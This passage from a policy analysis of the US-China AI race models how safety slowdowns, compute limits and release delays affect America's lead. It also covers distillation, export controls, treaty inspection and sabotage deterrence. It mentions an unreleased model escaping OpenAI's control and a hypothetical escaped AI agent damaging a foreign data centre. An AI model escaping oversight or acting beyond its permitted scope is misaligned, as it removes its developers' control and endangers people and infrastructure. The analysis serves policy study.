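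Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had linked three Chinese firms to more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic reported that five firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months. Copies lose some of the original model's ability, and smaller copies lose more. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics exam, while a copy with 32 billion parameters (adjustable values) scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

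Followers can also save money by buying training material later. Labs pay a premium for new reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises a task and a program grades the result. Months later, the sellers offer many of them to more buyers at much lower prices. A lab that can wait and pay a tenth of the price can spend the savings on something else.

Ideas spread through papers, job changes and gossip, and sometimes a release alone shows that a method works, as OpenAI's o1 did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But American labs learn from DeepSeek's papers too, so the exchange of ideas narrows the gap less than distillation does. Chinese researchers are also not leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 who worked at American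 institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Theft could matter much more, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the complete model.

Finally, Chinese labs use American chips. Rented chips abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled ones another fifth, according to IFP estimates in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled share higher, at about a third through 2025. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on rented servers. They could have made the same trip during an American slowdown, so a slowdown alone wouldn't cut off Chinese labs' access to American chips.

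### If American labs gave up compute

ChinaTalk first considers limits on what labs can use, such as compute or AI systems that automate research. It concludes that these limits would erase a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a lab that gives up half its compute doesn't lose half its lead. The table uses 3.25 months per doubling.

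| Compute American labs give up | Remaining advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 14.4-fold | 12.5 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 75% | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 0 |

A safety rule that used up a tenth of American labs' compute would shorten their lead over China by about two weeks. This supports the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the effect of safety rules is too small to matter.

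The zero in the last row is too pessimistic. A follower can't copy skills that the leader doesn't have, so copying would become less useful as Chinese labs caught up. The American lead would then be between zero and 6.5 months.

The table is also too optimistic because it assumes that a limit reduces the lead only once. In Gan's model, halving a lab's research compute makes it about 30% slower for as long as the limit lasts. If Chinese labs kept their speed, a 6.5-month lead would disappear in about 22 months. They would probably slow down somewhat because they would have fewer new American models to copy, but a limit that takes little off the lead in six months could still take a lot off it in three years. A fixed cap on compute would be worse than a percentage cut, since every doubling of Chinese compute would take another 3.25 months off the lead.

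If American labs are improving fastest, limits on automated research would reduce their lead less than it seems. Under Amodei's 60-day wait, a lab that would have doubled its capability every 30 days would still double it every 60, and a Chinese lab with a sixteenth of the chips would narrow the gap only if it doubled its capability in less than 60 days.

American customers currently buy most of the Nvidia chips that don't go to China. If compute limits forced the labs to cut back, Nvidia would have more reason to look for buyers abroad, so the limits would need firm export controls alongside them.

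### If American labs held back releases

ChinaTalk also considers letting labs build at full speed but making them test each model for longer before releasing it. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and Chinese labs match it seven months after release. They would match it in October, nine months after the American lab finished it. With an extra six-month hold, the lab would release the model in September and Chinese labs would match it the following April, 15 months after it was finished.

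Chinese labs would probably do better than that, because their own compute should keep them only about 13 months behind. Ideas and training data would also keep leaking during the delay. ChinaTalk therefore claims less than the example suggests. It expects release delays to preserve the true gap and thinks they might widen it.

Delaying the release of American models would make China appear to the public to be catching up. If Chinese models were 13 months behind the American labs' private models, and the models those labs sold were eight months behind their private ones, customers would see a gap of only five months. Politicians who judged the race by public rankings might then end the delays even though the delays were working.

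More seriously, delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. Delays would give outsiders time to prepare for a model that helps hackers, but OpenAI's first slowdown followed an escape by a model it had not yet released. The policy least likely to give China the lead therefore does little to prevent a loss of control inside a lab.

### What could overturn these estimates

A long pause would give China the lead. If American labs stopped improving their models altogether, Chinese labs would get close to the frontier within months by copying, though they would need capabilities of their own to pass it. Since they are about 13 months behind on compute alone, a six-month pause looks fairly safe, a year would use up nearly all of the lead, and two years would lose it. In Gan's model, a 12-month delay removes little more than a third of the risk of catastrophe, and removing most of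 it takes more than four years. The United States could perhaps manage the 12-month delay alone, but the longer one would require China to slow down too.

Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close the gap with America soon. David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. China also struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only about a fifth of what one leading manufacturer makes is usable. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, which helps it run less efficient chips but doesn't make up for the chips it lacks. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about the years after that.

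American chip sales to China could shorten the lead faster. IFP estimated that a rule allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 could give Chinese labs about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Beijing has in effect blocked the imports to protect its own industry. Sacks, who thinks every month counts, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was the White House's AI adviser. By the arithmetic above, doubling Chinese labs' compute would shorten America's lead by over six times as much as the safety rule that used a tenth of American labs' compute.

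Copying could also be hard to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning protects least in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and can check the code by running it.

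If the safeguards hold, Chinese labs' lag should gradually grow towards 13 months, which would give America more room to slow down. Delaying releases would then add little to the lead, because Chinese labs would already be learning much less from each release.

Recursive self-improvement would make each month of lead matter more, because AI capabilities would improve faster. CNAS (2026) warns that distillation lets Chinese developers secure gains just as AI may begin to speed up AI research. The Chinese lab MiniMax already says one of its models helped with its own training.

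Automated researchers still need chips to run on and to test their ideas with, so the labs with the most compute should benefit most. A strict limit on automated research would give up that advantage if Chinese labs didn't follow it. A limit that would shorten the American lead by a few weeks in ordinary times could shorten it by far more once AI is automating research. Unfortunately, a slowdown would also be most useful for safety during that period.

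### What export controls buy

American labs have room to slow down without losing the lead mostly because the United States has more computing power than China, and export controls have preserved much of that advantage. The United States and the Netherlands have blocked sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China since 2019, and American export controls have covered high-speed memory since December 2024. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

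RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that chip export controls hinder China without stopping it completely, and criticises officials for taking months to close loopholes. Better enforcement can help. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

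Since 19 November 2026, American rules have also covered large data centres abroad that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model is late and that a source blamed the rules for a possible delay into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. These accounts are anonymous and come from the first weeks of the rules, but they suggest that rented chips mattered a great deal to both companies.

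The controls also damage trust. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with a Chinese scholar, introduces them as part of a campaign "to hem in China's high‑technology industries". The consultant Paul Triolo, interviewed by AI Proem, argues that the controls have pushed China to develop its own chips, memory and software together, and that direct dialogue may matter more than further restrictions.

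American officials also object to distillation. When they raised it with Chinese regulators in July 2026, the regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Ending distillation might even help China in the long run. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the founder of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought imitators could catch up but would struggle to overtake.

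Beijing would probably find it easier to believe that the controls serve safety if American labs used the lead they protect to slow down. The controls would look like containment if the labs kept accelerating. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would need to be before it could slow down comfortably, nobody had a clear answer. If the government named a figure in advance, such as nine months, other people could hold it to that.

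## Could the United States and China agree on limits and check them?

In Gan's model, the slowdown that removes most of the danger takes almost six years, and American labs couldn't manage that alone. When *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind and keeps racing, the follower overtakes the slowed labs after about 14 months.

If both countries race, the model gives an 80% risk of catastrophe. A one-year pause by both cuts this to 27%, hardly better than the 29% if the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. If both pause for two years, which the leader couldn't risk doing alone, the risk falls to 7%. The 7% figure assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff can then prevent a catastrophe in the other. If it can't, the risk after a two-year pause is still 79%.

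The United States and China could both gain from an agreement that helped them avoid a shared catastrophe. To last, it must leave each country better off than racing or cheating would.

### When an agreement pays

Gan illustrates these conditions with invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly unless one gets ahead by cheating. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

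| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It cheats and the other finds out too late | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| It pauses while the other cheats | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better by cheating while the other pauses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone won't sustain the agreement as it could in a stag hunt, but inspection might. If the honest country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own programme and both get a payoff of 1.0, compared with 2.5 each from a joint pause and 3.2 for a country whose cheating isn't discovered in time. Cheating is then the better choice only if the chance of timely discovery is below about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly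 2.5.

Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every cheat, but they do have to be quick. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, that time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Faster detection costs more, and eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth. Gan calculates when that happens in a planned three-year pause.

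| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8, after which too little time is left to cheat successfully |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The honest country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60% of control in an open race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

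The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, much longer than any of these. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep growth in those stocks from shortening the window, although better algorithms could still shorten it.

The dates depend on values for which Gan says there is no evidence. His minimum level of inspection would make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. By his formula, cutting that rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much inspection as either country would pay for.

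The threat to resume racing must also be credible. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those from his takeoff scenario, a race is so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than resume racing if the other side cheats. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. In a milder scenario, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause brings too little benefit to justify the inspection.

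### What inspectors can count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computers are used as their owners say and checking that nobody has hidden other computers.

New chips are the easiest thing to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could follow each chip to its data centre.

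Existing chips are harder to account for. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total, though Epoch wasn't trying to find them all. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, largely by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an inspection system to fail.

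At a declared site, a country could record what it trained and let inspectors rerun a random part of the work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the record is probably honest. Power meters can then show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. Inspectors could also tap the cables between chips or rely on security features built into the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but gives only a schematic design. Baker and colleagues think cheats will be able to get around the technical methods until engineers have built and tested much more of them. Interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

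### What inspectors can't see

Research on better algorithms is hard to detect because much of it needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips. It would also need some of the few people who can advance the frontier. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, and inspectors could interview them or watch for those who disappear from public work. This will help less as AI takes over the research, because AI researchers can be copied and have no colleagues who would notice them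 missing.

Better algorithms also make large sites less necessary. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. A site with 1,000 chips might be too small for satellites to find.

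A lab's internal use of its models is just as hard to check. Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips, but a copy can run on just a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a country that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove that no copy survived. Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained at all, including models that could automate AI research. The acceleration of 2026 may already have made that difficult.

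Inspection can also reveal too much. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because each side was weighing the assurance that inspections gave against the spying they allowed. They agreed to ban all tests except underground ones, which both continued until the early 1990s. Similarly, a treaty that covered only large training runs could let the race continue in algorithms and internal use.

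### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries can restrain each other without a treaty. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether or not the rival controlled it, so the country would try to stop the project. It might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then attack power supplies or cooling systems with malware, and finally bomb data centres. If every government expects this, none will gain by trying to dominate the others. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and describes it as already the default.

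They doubt that a country could protect its data centres, since building them underground would take three to five times as long. They recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance which attacks would count as escalation, to keep any conflict small. A country could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and its rival might accept them to avoid attacks on ordinary AI services. They dismiss a pause that relies on promises alone, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret.

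MAIM could also provide the credible threat that is otherwise missing when a race would be very dangerous, because a country too afraid to resume its own programme could still disable the cheating country's.

The stand-off faces serious objections, however. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that it is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and disable them. Algorithms and internal use are hard to see, so sabotage has the same weaknesses as inspection. *Against Racing to AGI* adds that if labs became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first AGI would be so valuable that a country would rush out an unsafe system before its rival could act.

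Nuclear deterrence also had a clearer trigger, a missile launch. The threat from an AI project grows gradually, and the two governments may disagree about when it justifies a response. They may also disagree about whether an incident was an accident. If an escaped American AI agent damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might reasonably take it for deliberate sabotage.

### Warnings and shared safety research

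A way to report accidents quickly would reduce that danger. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Congress hasn't yet passed the FRONTIER Act, which would require American companies to report such incidents.

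Warnings could also cover planned training. Daley considers an agreement to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Both countries could keep training without being caught by surprise. Such an agreement is easier to reach than a cap if both expect leads to be temporary, but a leader that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to give warning.

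Sharing safety research requires less trust than a cap, but it does little by itself. Gan calculates the risk if both countries continue until they finish the takeoff. If they race at full speed, letting the follower adopt half of the leader's safety advances cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%. If the leader slows down and spends a quarter of its compute on safety, the same sharing cuts the risk from 90% to 35%, because both countries have more time to learn.

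In Gan's pause, matched safety research also makes the agreement more valuable, so it lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Gan assumes that safety research never makes AI systems more capable. In practice, methods for supervising AI systems sometimes do, so the leader would hesitate to share some of the most useful ones.

### Sharing the benefits

If coming second were less harmful, a country would have less reason to cheat and less to fear from a rival that did. Gan's payoffs can be used to estimate how much sharing might be needed. If a country that cheated successfully had to give its rival a share s of the value of control, its own payoff would be 3.2 × (1 − s). Once s reached about 22%, this would fall below the 2.5 from keeping the agreement, and cheating would leave the country worse off even without inspectors.

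But the promise to share would come from a country that had just broken its word. Sharing helps most if the winner can't undo it. A country could, for instance, let its rival own part of its AI companies, or put some of its data centres in the rival's territory, where the rival could seize them. Giving a rival copies of the best models would be even harder to reverse, but it would also spread whatever dangers they carry. Medicines and cheap AI services are safer to share.

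Sharing could also persuade the weaker country to join. If the leader would get 60% of control in an open race, the follower gains so little from a pause that the agreement fails after about three months. With an even split, the agreement lasts about nineteen months.

Military power is harder to divide, so the loser would also want some assurance about how the winner would use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make a promise of restraint credible. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American models are trained to follow. But this training sometimes fails, and Beijing would need a way to check which rules a model had learned.

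So far, the two governments have mostly offered benefits to other countries, not to each other. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. Pax Silica, a US-led group with 24 signatories, works on supply chains for chips and minerals. When the United Nations (UN) consulted on AI governance before its first global dialogue in July, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A treaty that offered only safety would therefore have limited appeal outside the two leading countries.

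### Two treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, which chemical companies were already developing. Cheating could also be detected by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

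The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and was partly hidden behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

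Chips resemble ozone-destroying chemicals in ways that would help an AI agreement. A few companies make them, and members could refuse to supply non-members, much as American export controls already deny chips to China. Members could also share benefits through payments to poorer countries. AI algorithms are more like germs, since a small laboratory can work on them under civilian cover without leaving any trace in the atmosphere.

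Time is the largest difference. The world took about six years to notice the extra CFC-11 and could wait that long because ozone recovers over decades. In Gan's example, an honest country has a year at most. The most capable AI also has no obvious substitute, although narrower systems could provide some of its benefits. The right to inspect isn't enough on its own. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none ever has.

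### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on AI's dangers in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a meeting in Switzerland the following year went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Beijing saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

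Chinese officials now sound more worried about losing control, but no less suspicious of Washington. *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in September the head of Chinese intelligence warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official thought the warning reflected private opinion inside Xi's government. The same week, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said the American approach served no one's interests. Senior American officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement.

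After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's name for all AI. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and described its purpose in almost the same words, to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Both statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also mention the incident channel, but neither mentions any limit on development.

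Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi's view that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but he expected no change in the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). He also repeated that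 "whoever wins SI wins", and at the same summit he opposed global rules on AI.

Other governments and the United Nations have sought international agreements on AI. The Next Web reported in November that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera reported the same month that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. On 30 November the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact".

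| Arrangement | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US-China nuclear pledge, 2024 | AI stays out of nuclear command and control | Inspection |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Talks and warnings | Limits on AI, an agreed threshold for warnings |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | People involved in military decisions | A published explanation, inspection |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts | Deadlines, common limits, the two leading countries |
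| UN goal, November 2026 | A global framework within a year | Countries' agreement |
| Manchester Compact, proposed | Human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks | A text, signatories |

None of these arrangements legally limits how fast the United States or China develops AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, and Washington doesn't want to help it do so.

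The rules that constrain developers are domestic. The Los Angeles Times reports that Beijing already had a process similar to Washington's loose framework for releasing advanced models. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Comparing tests would give each government some idea of what the other considers dangerous, which negotiators would need to know before agreeing on a limit.
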